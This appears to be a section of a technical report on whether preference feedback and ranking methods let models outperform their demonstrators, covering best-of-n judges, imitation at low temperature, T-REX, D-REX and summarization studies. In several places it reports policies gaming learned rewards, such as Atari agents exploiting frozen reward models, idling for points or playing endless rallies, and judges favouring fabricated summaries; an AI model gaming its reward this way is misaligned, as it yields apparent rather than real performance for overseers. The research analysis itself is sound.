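$$\text{change in quality} = n\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(q,\;U^{\,n-1}\big)$$

where $q$ is quality and $U$ is the score's rank among the policy's outputs, from 0 to 1. With $n=16$, a summary at the 95th percentile has a weight of 0.46 and one at the median has a weight of 0.00003. Almost everything depends on which summaries the judge puts at the very top.

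Suppose a judge ranks ordinary summaries perfectly but puts fabricated ones above all of them. Fabrications make up 5% of the samples, and each is five points worse than the average ordinary summary, with $s$ equal to one point. This judge is right on about 90% of pairs. Best-of-2 improves average quality by about 0.27 points, but best-of-16 chooses a fabrication 56% of the time and lowers average quality by about 1.8 points.

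The same asymmetry holds when answers are simply right or wrong. If a judge never approves a wrong answer, drawing more samples makes up for the right answers it rejects. Wrongly approved answers put a ceiling on accuracy, as *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) shows. Suppose 20% of a policy's answers are right, and the judge approves 70% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. An approved answer is then right only 64% of the time, however many samples the policy draws.

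Developers often know only the rate at which raters agree with each other, which doesn't show how accurate they are. In the model, two unbiased raters who are each right 73% of the time agree on only 64% of pairs, because their mistakes are independent. Two raters who overvalue confidence with $w=3$ agree on 82% of pairs but are right on 44%.

Agreement also depends on which pairs the raters see. Gooding and Mansoor (2023) point out in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that raters agree more when two summaries differ clearly in quality, so a developer can raise the agreement rate by choosing easier pairs. They trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons. The set with the lowest agreement produced the least accurate reward model, but a set with a mixture of high and low agreement produced a more accurate one than the set with the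 highest agreement. Accuracy still meant predicting raters' choices, and Gooding and Mansoor cite earlier studies in which crowd workers' ratings of summaries did not correlate with those of experts.

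## Whether imitation is limited to the demonstrator's level

The first premise of the common argument is that an imitator can at best match its demonstrators, which is also the standard view among researchers who train agents by imitation. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey of the field, describes the aim as replicating an expert's behavior and not, in general, outperforming the expert.

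Taken literally, the mathematics is even less favorable to imitation. The imitation loss is lowest when the model produces every output exactly as often as the demonstrators do, and that includes the bad ones. Suppose three people each wrote a third of the summaries, with an average quality of 4, 6 and 8 out of 10. A perfect imitator writes like each of them a third of the time, so its summaries average 6. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove the general version for $k$ demonstrators:

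$$R_{\text{imitator}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_i \;\le\; \max_i R_i$$

where $R_i$ is the average quality of demonstrator $i$'s work. The imitator matches the best demonstrator only if all of them are equally good.

However, the proof holds only if the developer samples from the model without altering its probabilities, each demonstrator contributes equally on every topic, and training reaches the exact minimum of the loss, so that nothing remains of what the model knew beforehand. Developers routinely break all three conditions, and breaking any one of them can let a model outperform its demonstrators without any comparisons.

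### Averaging out mistakes

When a model generates text, the developer can set a *temperature* $\tau$, which changes the probability $p(y)$ of each possible next token to

$$p_\tau(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/\tau}}$$

A sampling temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability toward options that were already likely, and near zero the model always picks the most likely option, which amounts to taking a vote among the demonstrators.

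Suppose three demonstrators answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right on 34.3% of the questions and exactly two are right on another 44.1%, so the majority is right on 78.4%. When they split two to one, a perfect imitator gives the majority's answer 67% of the time at temperature 1, 80% at 0.5, and 94% at 0.25. Over all the questions, the imitator is right 70% of the time at temperature 1, the same as each demonstrator, and 78.4% of the time near temperature zero. With eleven equally skilled demonstrators, the near-zero figure would reach 92%.

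An imitator can outperform even a single demonstrator if her mistakes are random slips rather than fixed beliefs. If she would answer any given question correctly seven times out of ten, the correct answer is always her most likely one, so a model that reproduces her answer probabilities makes no mistakes when sampled at near-zero temperature.

Voting can also work when most of the answers are wrong, provided they are wrong in different ways. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed this in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places, and simulated experts who each knew a random 20% of the facts and held false beliefs about the rest. Then they fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on paragraphs by 100 of these experts. At temperature 1 the model was about as accurate as a single expert, but at temperature 0 it completed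 over 80% of the facts correctly. For a typical fact, about 20 experts gave the true answer, while the other 80 gave many different false ones. On a yes-or-no question, all the wrong answers are the same, so a majority vote among three people who are each right 40% of the time is right only 35% of the time.

### The chess experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess, starting with about a billion games that people played on the website Lichess in 2023. They made three training sets by excluding players rated above 1000, 1300 or 1500, and trained a 50-million-parameter model on each set to predict the next character in the written list of moves. The training data did not include board positions, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three difficulty levels, and forfeited a game if it failed to produce a legal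 move in five tries.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. Under the usual rating formula, a 1500 player should score about 95% against a 1000 player. The models beat their caps only at low temperatures. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. In games by the model capped at 1000, the low temperature raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by over five points in some positions. This fits the theory, since weak players tend to play reasonably until they blunder, and they blunder at different moments.

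In *Transcendence*, a blog post on the same work, Zhang and Malach (2024) compare the model to a novice who plays whichever move an auditorium of weak players shouts loudest. They took the idea from an earlier program, Maia 1, which learned from players rated 1100 to 1200 but consistently played at about 1500.

The model capped at 1500 did no better than its players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is roughly a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player isn't a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. Their data gives this some support. In common positions, players' moves varied most in the set capped at 1000 and least in the set capped at 1500, so the 1500 set had the least disagreement for a vote to resolve. But all three models ended up near 1500, which could also be about the limit for so small a model playing without seeing the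 board.

For language models, the evidence on low temperature is mixed. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, lowered the temperature of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with no training beyond pretraining, from 1 to 0.25. Its score on competition mathematics rose from 39.0% to 63.1%, but its score on graduate-level science questions with four options rose only from 28.6% to 31.4%, not far above guessing. The model's instruction-following version gained about two points in mathematics and nothing in science. A low temperature helps only if the model already tends towards the right answer. These tests also don't compare the model with the people whose text it learned from, so they don't show that a low temperature takes it past its demonstrators.

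Low temperature is also an imperfect vote in long answers, because it works on one token at a time. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that this differs from favoring the most likely complete answers. Low temperature can favor a common first step even if that step leads to many different answers that are each unlikely. A developer can instead sample many complete solutions and take the most common final result. That works for a math problem with a numerical answer, but not for summaries of the beach post, because hardly any two would be identical.

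### Combining different people's skills

An imitator can score higher than any of its demonstrators when they know different things. Suppose a doctor and a lawyer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 50% in the other's, so each scores 70% on an even mixture. If both write equally often about both fields, a perfect imitator also scores 70%. But if the doctor writes 90% of the medical answers and the lawyer writes 90% of the legal ones, the imitator scores 86%. This improvement doesn't require a low temperature, because most of the training answers in each field already come from the person who knows it better.

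For two demonstrators $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues prove that an imitator can beat both of them in this way only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g_a(x)-g_b(x))\big] > 0$$

where $r_a(x)$ is how well $a$ answers question $x$ and $g_a(x)$ is the share of the training answers to such questions that $a$ wrote. In other words, people must write more about what they know better. In the fictional world, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas and made their simulated experts write mostly about areas they knew. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, even though each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts.

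A model can sometimes also answer questions that none of its demonstrators could. One expert might know who founded a company and another where that person was born, so neither can say where the company's founder was born. Abreu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on single facts and 80,000 examples of two-step questions that individual experts could answer. It then answered 34% of the two-step questions that no expert could, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. When the model could write down the intermediate step first, it answered over 60%.

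These results all come from an artificial world where the experts made either no errors or random ones. They show that imitation can combine people's knowledge, but not how often real demonstrators differ in the ways this requires.

### Knowledge from pretraining

A pretrained model may have learned more about antibiotics than the person who shows it how to lay out an answer about them. It can copy the layout and supply the content itself.

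Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, with a weaker model as the demonstrator. The student, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, initially solved 60.2% of a set of competition problems, and the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher solved 59.0%. After imitating the teacher's worked solutions, the student solved 71.2%. It reached 70.2% even when it imitated only solutions with wrong final answers, so it can't have gained much from the answers themselves. It probably learned to work through problems at length, using mathematics it already knew.

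The teacher had acquired this habit through reinforcement learning with an answer checker, so the checker's feedback had already shaped the demonstrations. Yuan and colleagues also tried a teacher without such training, a model with 32 billion parameters that solved about 60% of the problems. The student that copied it solved 67.2% but did slightly worse than this teacher on two other mathematics tests. The teachers generated their demonstrations at temperature zero, which may account for some of the gain.

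Imitating weak demonstrations can also make a model worse. When the teacher was a tiny model that solved 32.2% of the problems, imitation lowered the student's score from 60.2% to 52.0%, which was still far above the teacher's. If training had reached the exact minimum of the loss, the student would have fallen to the teacher's level.

### Imitating only the best demonstrations

A developer can also throw out the worse demonstrations and train a model to imitate the rest, which is called *filtered imitation*. If the developer discards the careless 20% of the earlier demonstrator's summaries, a perfect imitator of the remainder writes only good ones. Filtering would also address the complaint of Meta's Llama 2 developers that a model learns from badly written demonstrations as well as good ones.

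This is a borderline case, because the training is ordinary imitation but somebody has to judge the demonstrations first. (Training a chess model only on players rated above 2000 would count as filtered imitation, with the results of their past games as the judge.) *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats filtering as imitation weighted by a reward, with ordinary fine-tuning as the special case in which every demonstration gets the same reward. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that it maximizes a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective. If $R(y)$ is 1 for demonstrations that the judge keeps and 0 for the others, and $\mu$ is the distribution of demonstrations before filtering, then

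$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(y)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[R(y)\log\pi(y)\big] + \text{constant}$$

The left side is how often the policy's own outputs would satisfy the judge, and filtered imitation maximizes the right side. The inequality follows from $x \ge 1+\log x$, with $x = \pi(y)/\mu(y)$. The bound becomes loose as the policy moves away from the demonstrations, so filtered imitation mostly keeps the policy close to them. *Agent Q* (2024) reports that such methods tend to do worse than full reinforcement learning, particularly on reasoning tasks.

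When Yuan and colleagues kept only the demonstrations with correct final answers, the student of the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher solved 79.0% of the problems instead of 71.2%, close to the 80.2% that reinforcement learning achieved. With the tiny teacher, filtering raised the score from 52.0% to 69.2%. These gains of about 8 and 17 points came from the judge, in this case an answer key, because the filtered demonstrations were a subset of the originals.

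Filtering human demonstrations takes a lot of human time. In the earlier model of best-of-n, a judge gains as much from choosing among 16 human summaries as from choosing among 16 equally varied machine summaries. But at five minutes each, the human summaries take 80 minutes to write, while a language model can generate 16 with almost no human time.

### Mistakes that demonstrators share

The three-demonstrator example assumed independent mistakes. Suppose instead that all three hold the same false belief on 20% of the questions. On the rest, each is right 87.5% of the time, independently of the others, so each is still right 70% of the time overall. The majority is right on 76.6% of all questions, which is not much worse than before. But adding demonstrators with the same false beliefs can never raise that above 80%, whereas a large enough crowd with fully independent mistakes would be right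 almost every time.

Lowering the temperature can make shared mistakes more common. In a toy example from *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026), a model facing an arithmetic problem starts by guessing 60% of the time and by planning 40% of the time, although planning is more likely to give the right answer. At a temperature of 0.25, it guesses 84% of the time. Similarly, if most people who summarize their own posts left out context that seemed obvious to them, an imitator at low temperature would leave it out almost every time, even where a minority of demonstrators had included it.

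Abreu and colleagues think people without expertise often share misconceptions. Imitation can still overcome these if people who know better write most of the relevant demonstrations, or if the model learned the better answer in pretraining and fine-tuning hasn't overwritten it. If neither is true, the imitation loss has no term favoring the minority's better answer, so some judgment of quality has to come from elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues interpret their chess result as the removal of errors, not as evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

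An imitator can therefore beat individual demonstrators by a wide margin, but it largely inherits the mistakes and gaps they have in common. A rater who doesn't share the demonstrators' mistake and can see that planning beats guessing could reverse the 60–40 split. Lowering the sampling temperature may remove many random slips without preference feedback, so a fair test of preference feedback should compare it with an imitator that samples at a low temperature.

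## Learning from rankings to outperform the demonstrator

The second step of the common argument is that comparisons can carry information about outputs that are better than any the demonstrators produce. This claim is hard to check for summaries, because nobody knows their true quality. It is easier to check in video games and simulated robotics, where a program computes the true score. Researchers can hide the score during training, then use it to check whether the policy outperforms its demonstrators.

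### Why demonstrations alone leave the goal unclear

A learner could outperform a clumsy demonstrator if it were trained to pursue the demonstrator's goal. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is a family of methods for inferring that goal. The developer searches for a reward function (a rule that gives points to each situation) that would explain the demonstrations, and then trains a policy to collect as many points as possible.

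Most of these methods treat a reward function as a good explanation if it makes the demonstrator's behavior nearly optimal. Suppose a simulated robot runs ten meters and falls over. A reward for running ten meters and falling over makes this behavior optimal. So does a reward of zero for everything, because then no behavior is better than any other. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, point out that a single ranked pair rules out the all-zero reward, since the better run must have a higher total reward.

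Even expert demonstrations leave much about the reward undetermined. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) gives the example of an agent with three possible actions, one of which the expert always takes. A reward of 1 for that action and 0 for the other two makes the expert optimal, but it treats the other two as equally bad, even if one is harmless and the other is a disaster. If the first action became unavailable, an agent with this reward would have no basis for choosing between the other two, whereas a ranking of all three would show which is better.

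If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, each comparison rules out some of the possible weights. In the idealized case where comparisons are random and each eliminates half of the remaining wrong weights, seven comparisons eliminate about 99% of all the wrong weights. Real comparisons overlap more in what they rule out. For example, twelve ranked runs contain 66 pairs, but many of those results follow from others, and the whole ranking carries at most 29 bits of information.

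### T-REX

The method that Brown and colleagues built on this idea is called Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation, or T-REX. (A trajectory is a recorded run of a game or robot.) It works as follows:

1. Collect a small set of runs of varying quality, all of them poor, and rank them.
2. Cut short clips from the runs and pair them up. Each clip inherits the rank of its run, so some labels are wrong, but a dozen runs provide thousands of training pairs. For most of the games, the clip from the better run also had to start no earlier than the other one, so that the start of a good run never competed with the end of a bad one.
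3. Train a reward model to predict which clip came from the better run.
4. Train a policy by reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores, with no further rankings.

The loss in step 3 is the Bradley–Terry loss, except that the score of a clip is the sum of the scores of its individual moments:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clips}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(R_{\text{better}} - R_{\text{worse}}\big)\big], \qquad R_{\text{clip}} = \sum_{s\,\in\,\text{clip}} r_\theta(s)$$

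Here $R_{\text{better}}$ and $R_{\text{worse}}$ are the total scores of the clips from the better and worse runs, and $r_\theta(s)$ is the score of moment $s$. Because the model scores moments, it can score a run unlike any in the data. Suppose one robot covers five meters, another covers ten in the same time, and the second ranks higher. A reward model that gives one point per meter fits this ranking and gives a 40-meter run four times the score of the better demonstration. A model that rewards only the first ten meters fits the ranking equally well but scores the 40-meter run no higher than the ten-meter one, so the ranking doesn't determine which of the two the network learns.

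For the robot tests, Brown and colleagues took demonstrations from a reinforcement learning agent early in its training and ranked them by true score. They trained five reward networks on different random pairs and averaged their outputs, so that the score depended less on any one network. The goal was to move forward as far as possible. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, the best of the nine worst runs covered 12.5 units, and the T-REX policy covered 46.9. For the one-legged Hopper, the distance rose from 3.7 to 15.1, close to the 15.9 achieved by an agent trained on the true reward. The four-legged Ant improved from 1.6 to 4.9 in the first test, but in the second, T-REX covered only 7.3, compared with 54.6 for the best demonstration.

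The researchers used 12 runs from each of eight Atari games and hid the score display from the reward model. They repeated the experiment with rankings from crowd workers, who watched pairs of runs on video. Six workers judged each pair, and the majority answer became the label.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, crowd ranking | Accuracy of crowd ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
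| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 | 59% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 3 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

With true rankings, the best of three T-REX training runs beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. The Q\*bert result is partly luck, because the learned reward predicted the true score poorly and the policy happened to find that it could repeatedly lure an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration showed. An imitation baseline that learned from the same recordings scored below the average demonstration in every game, although it had to infer the demonstrator's actions from the video.

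The rankings in these experiments included no run better than the best demonstration. The third step of the common argument, that comparisons provide information about better outputs only if raters can recognize quality they can't produce, is therefore too strong. A judge who can correctly order poor runs may give the reward model enough information to extrapolate to better ones.

The judge doesn't have to be very accurate either. In the Hopper task, T-REX tolerated wrong rankings on up to about 15% of pairs. The crowd workers made more mistakes than that in most games, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games. Accuracy alone doesn't explain which five. The Beam Rider labels were right only 63% of the time and worked as well as perfect ones, while the Pong labels were right 80% of the time and produced a policy that did worse than the best demonstration. The outcome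 probably also depends on which pairs the workers got wrong and whether their mistakes followed a pattern the reward model could learn.

Brown and colleagues also tested T-REX on demonstrations by human novices in five games, again with true rankings. T-REX beat the best novice score in Q\*bert (6,869 against 875), Space Invaders (1,092 against 470) and Video Pinball (20,000 against 4,210). It fell short of the best novice score in Montezuma's Revenge (0 against 2,600) and Ms Pacman (551 against 1,360).

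### Rankings without a judge

In another version of the robot tests, Brown and colleagues ranked the runs by when they occurred in the agent's training, assuming that later runs were better. The resulting policies beat the best demonstration in all but the second Ant test. No one judged the runs, but their order still contained information about the true reward because the agent had improved by training on it.

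Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation (D-REX), the method in Brown and colleagues' second 2019 paper, needs only unranked demonstrations. The developer first trains a policy to imitate them. The policy then plays many times while a program replaces a share of its actions with random ones, for instance 2%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Runs with fewer random actions rank higher. The rest of the method is the same as T-REX.

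The ranking rests on the assumption that random actions make the policy worse. Suppose the imitator chooses well in a share $b$ of situations and random actions are almost always bad. If random actions replace a share $e$ of the imitator's actions, the share of all actions that are bad becomes about $1-b(1-e)$. For an imitator that chooses well 60% of the time, replacing half its actions raises the share of bad actions from 40% to about 70%. In the experiments, the imitators' scores fell almost steadily as noise increased.

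D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, again counting the best of three training runs. It scored 973 on HalfCheetah, where the best demonstration scored 188, and 248 on Enduro, where the best demonstration scored 134. The exception was Pong, where D-REX scored −9.5 and the best demonstration 14. Plain imitation scored about as well as the average demonstration.

Some of this success comes simply from surviving longer, which usually earns more points in Atari games. Brown and colleagues therefore also trained agents that received one point for every moment they stayed alive. In Beam Rider, such an agent scored 5,584, compared with 7,220 for D-REX and 2,216 for the best demonstration. Survival-trained agents also beat the best demonstration in Breakout and Q\*bert, but scored zero in Enduro, where a player can survive without doing anything. D-REX also relied on some human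 judgment. For the Atari games, the researchers added recordings of an idle player and ranked them last, because some agents had otherwise learned to wait at the start screen and collect small rewards.

The same paper proves a condition under which a policy trained on a learned reward must outperform the demonstrations:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(D) \;>\; \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\,\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma}$$

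The left side is the room for improvement, meaning the expected true reward of the best possible policy minus the average of the demonstrations. The term $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how far the trained policy is from the best one in the features it accumulates, and $\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty$ is the reward model's largest error in any situation. Each step into the future counts for $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. (The learned reward has to be a weighted sum of features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1.)

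With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound multiplies the reward error by 200. If the best policy earns 50, the demonstrations average 30 and $\epsilon_\Phi$ is 5, the theorem guarantees an improvement over the demonstrations only if the reward model's error stays below 0.075 in every situation, including those no demonstration reached. A policy can still outperform the demonstrations when this condition isn't met, and a developer who doesn't know the true reward can't check whether it is.

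The inequality has no term for how well anyone judges, since only the errors in the learned reward matter, wherever that reward came from. D-REX therefore contradicts the claim that comparisons help "only when" raters recognize quality beyond the demonstrators' level. Ranking a demonstration above random behavior is also a judgment, but almost anyone could make it without insight into better performance.

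D-REX has a weakness that a human judge could correct. Its reward model learns to favor whatever becomes rarer as noise increases. If a player always hides in the left corner, noise makes hiding rarer, so the model will probably reward hiding. A person ranking real runs might notice that the runs with less hiding went better, if the runs differed in how much the player hid.

### When good demonstrations make rankings unnecessary

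*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) compared rankings with demonstrations in 100 small grid worlds, measuring policy loss, the amount by which the trained policy falls short of the best possible one. Its method, Bayesian REX, uses the same kind of loss as T-REX but samples many reward functions that fit the rankings, which also shows how uncertain the reward is.

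With 20 random walks as demonstrations, Bayesian REX had a loss of 0.006, while standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which ignores rankings, had a loss of 3.078. The standard method assumes that the demonstrator is trying to do well and mostly succeeding, so it inferred the wrong rewards from the random walks. A variant given labels for good and bad walks reduced the loss only to 0.843.

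When the standard method received 20 optimal demonstrations, its loss was 0.009, practically the same as that of Bayesian REX with ranked random walks. With only two demonstrations, the loss was 0.044 for optimal ones and 1.779 for ranked walks. Bayesian REX also did worse than the standard method (0.034 against 0.009) when both had 20 optimal demonstrations and it had to generate its own rankings by placing random walks below them. In these worlds, correctly ranked random walks could be as useful as optimal demonstrations, but a developer who had optimal demonstrations didn't need the rankings. The worlds had only four features, and the true reward was a weighted sum of them, which makes extrapolation much easier than in an Atari game.

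### Comparisons during training

T-REX and D-REX use rankings made before the policy starts learning. Christiano and colleagues instead collected comparisons of the policy's behavior throughout training, starting when it acted at random. They compared the results with reinforcement learning on the true reward, not with imitation.

On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match training on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons from a simulated rater, who always preferred the clip with more true reward, the policies did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit for behavior that tends to lead to reward later. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons per game, the policies improved substantially in most of the seven games, but the Q\*bert policy never got past the first level, possibly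 because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, a racing game, training on human comparisons worked better than training on the true score. An agent that tried random actions rarely overtook another car, so the true score gave it little to learn from, but the human raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

The researchers also taught Hopper to do backflips in less than an hour, using 900 of their own comparisons. Backflips are the clearest example of a behavior that people can recognize but would struggle to demonstrate, though nobody measured how well people could control the robot.

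*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added demonstrations to this method. An expert game tester played three to nine episodes of each of nine games. The policy first imitated these episodes, then improved using up to 6,800 comparisons while still being trained to favor the tester's actions. In the version whose results are given below, a program labeled clips of the tester as better than clips of the early policy, and a simulated rater made the other comparisons.

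| Game | Tester's average | Comparisons only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 |
| Beam Rider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 |
| Hero | 71,023 | no gain from more labels | 35,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 |

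Even with a rater who made no mistakes, the combined method scored below the tester in six of the nine games. It still beat pure imitation in every game except Private Eye, because pure imitation did badly in most of them. So the comparisons mostly helped a weak imitator catch up, which doesn't require a rater who can recognize better play than the tester's. In Private Eye, adding comparisons made performance much worse unless the program also labeled the tester's clips as better.

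In experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score, but they were harmful in Enduro, where the tester played poorly. When the researchers gradually removed the incentive to imitate the tester's actions, the Enduro policy improved, but the policies for Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye got worse.

Human raters did about as well as the simulated one in most games, better in Beam Rider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. They mislabeled 5% to 10% of pairs, and their preferences also differed from the game's scoring. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalized dying, which doesn't lower the score, and the policy became passive. In Pong they cared more about hitting the ball than winning the point.

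The T-REX results are also less impressive when compared with the tester's scores, because doubling a very weak demonstrator's score is a much smaller achievement than surpassing a good demonstrator. In Seaquest, T-REX improved on a best demonstration of 600, while the tester averaged over 74,000. T-REX outscored the tester in only two of the seven games that appear in both studies, Breakout and Pong.

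### What the successes depended on

All of these methods need data of varied quality, because nothing can be learned from ranking equally good runs. For Enduro, the agent that supplied the T-REX demonstrations scored zero for its first 3,000 training updates, so Brown and colleagues had to use runs from later in its training. Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye award points so rarely that two short clips often contain none, and the simulated rater must label them equal.

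The features that separate bad runs from mediocre ones must also separate mediocre runs from good ones. In Pong, the T-REX reward model learned to reward long games, which are a sign of progress for a beginner but don't win points. Bayesian REX made a similar mistake in Beam Rider. It predicted a reward of 102.5 for a player who did nothing until the emulator timed out, but only 57.6 for a player who scored 2,587 points. The mistake was detectable from the uncertainty estimate, since some of the reward functions that fitted the rankings gave the idle player a very low score.

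New comparisons can correct such errors. In Breakout, Brown and colleagues added two runs to the ranking for Bayesian REX. They ranked an idle run at the bottom and put a run by a policy that averaged 401 points at the top, whereas the best original demonstration had scored 32. The predicted reward for idling fell from 41.2 to −5.0, and the cautious estimate for the strong policy rose from −370 to 289. In this case, a judge had to recognize play far above the demonstrators' level, although it was easy to tell apart from doing nothing.

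Judging the policy's latest behavior matters for the same reason. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start, some Pong policies learned to avoid losing points but never to score, and played endless rallies. Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models that had already worked and used them to train new policies. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new policies found loopholes, and their true scores collapsed while the predicted reward rose. T-REX also uses a frozen reward model. Brown and colleagues tested it on two of these games, Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, and it failed in both.

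Finally, the policy has to be able to reach the better behavior. A perfect rater couldn't help in Montezuma's Revenge while the policy never got far from the start, because no clip showed anything worth preferring. A fifth of the tester's demonstrations, typically a single episode, was enough to improve results significantly in the hardest games to explore.

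## Evidence from summarization

Summaries don't come with a score, as video games do, so researchers have to ask people which are better. Stiennon and colleagues (2020) used people's answers to train models whose summaries readers preferred to the human-written ones the models had first learned to imitate. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tested whether the same labelers would have achieved more by writing demonstrations instead of comparing summaries.

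### Beating the Reddit summaries

Stiennon and colleagues began with about three million Reddit posts and kept 123,169 whose authors had written a summary of 24 to 48 tokens. They trained models to imitate these summaries, then collected 64,832 comparisons from hired labelers. In each cycle, labelers compared summaries from the latest policies, older policies and Reddit. The researchers then trained a new reward model on all the comparisons so far, and the next policy generated new summaries to compare.

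Raters in an earlier OpenAI project liked summaries that copied sentences from the post and often disagreed with the researchers about quality, and the resulting model mostly copied. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained their labelers, gave them regular feedback and dismissed the weakest. Each labeler also wrote down what the two summaries seemed to mean before reading the post, because someone who has already read it can easily miss an ambiguity in a summary. The comparisons took the labelers thousands of hours.

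In the final evaluation, labelers preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time. The rate was 43% for an imitation-trained model ten times as large and about 70% for a feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters. The imitation-trained models used temperature zero, which had worked best for them, so low-temperature sampling can't explain the feedback-trained models' advantage.

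Some of this advantage came from length, because the feedback-trained models had learned to use more of the 48 tokens and a longer summary can include more of the post. The researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted labelers' choices from the two summaries' sources and the ratio of their lengths, then used it to estimate the results for summaries of equal length. The larger feedback-trained model would still have won about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of its advantage over an imitation-trained model of the same size. A developer could probably have gained some of that third without comparisons, by imitating only the longer Reddit summaries.

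Labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7. They gave the top score to 45% of the summaries from the larger feedback-trained model, 20% of those from the imitation-trained model of the same size, and 23% of the Reddit users' summaries. The feedback-trained model was better on every measure, especially coverage (how much of the important information a summary includes). The imitation-trained model's summaries were rated nearly as highly as the Reddit users', so training it on more summaries of the same kind would probably have helped little.

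### How well the raters could judge

Labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of pairs of summaries from the smaller imitation-trained model, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). Across the training data, two labelers agreed on 72% of pairs. Taking the majority of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one answer per pair so that they could cover more pairs. When they dropped answers that labelers had been unsure about, the reward model generally became less accurate, which fits the earlier calculation that a reward model can average out random mistakes.

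Labelers agreed less often as the summaries improved. They agreed on 71% of pairs of summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter imitation-trained model, but on only 60% of pairs from its feedback-trained counterpart (with a standard error of six points). If their mistakes were independent, their accuracy under the model from earlier in this report would be about 78% on the first kind of pair and 69% on the second. The feedback-trained model's summaries may also have been more alike, which would make them harder for anyone to compare.

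Even 69% agreement would be well above chance, and the summaries being compared were mostly better than the demonstrations. This is close to the fairer test of judging described earlier, though agreement can also come from shared taste. Always choosing the longer summary would have matched the labelers on 56% of these pairs.

When two summaries came from the larger feedback-trained model, labelers preferred the one with the higher probability under the imitation-trained model only 47% of the time. This may be partly because imitation-trained models tend to give shorter summaries a higher probability. The reward model, trained on the comparisons, predicted the labelers' choice 62% of the time, so the comparisons had clearly supplied information about good summaries that the imitation-trained model's probabilities lacked.

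The choice of pairs affects what a reward model learns from such data. Gooding and Mansoor also compared their four reward models with expert ratings of news summaries. The model trained on the pairs with the highest agreement tracked factual consistency (a rank correlation of 0.75) better than relevance (0.51). The model trained on a mixture of high- and low-agreement pairs showed the opposite pattern, with correlations of 0.35 for consistency and 0.74 for relevance. One plausible reason is that raters quickly agree on factual errors but disagree about which details matter.

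### Training too hard on the reward model

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could rely on a reward model by training several policies against an early version of theirs, varying the strength of the KL penalty. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the Reddit users' summaries.

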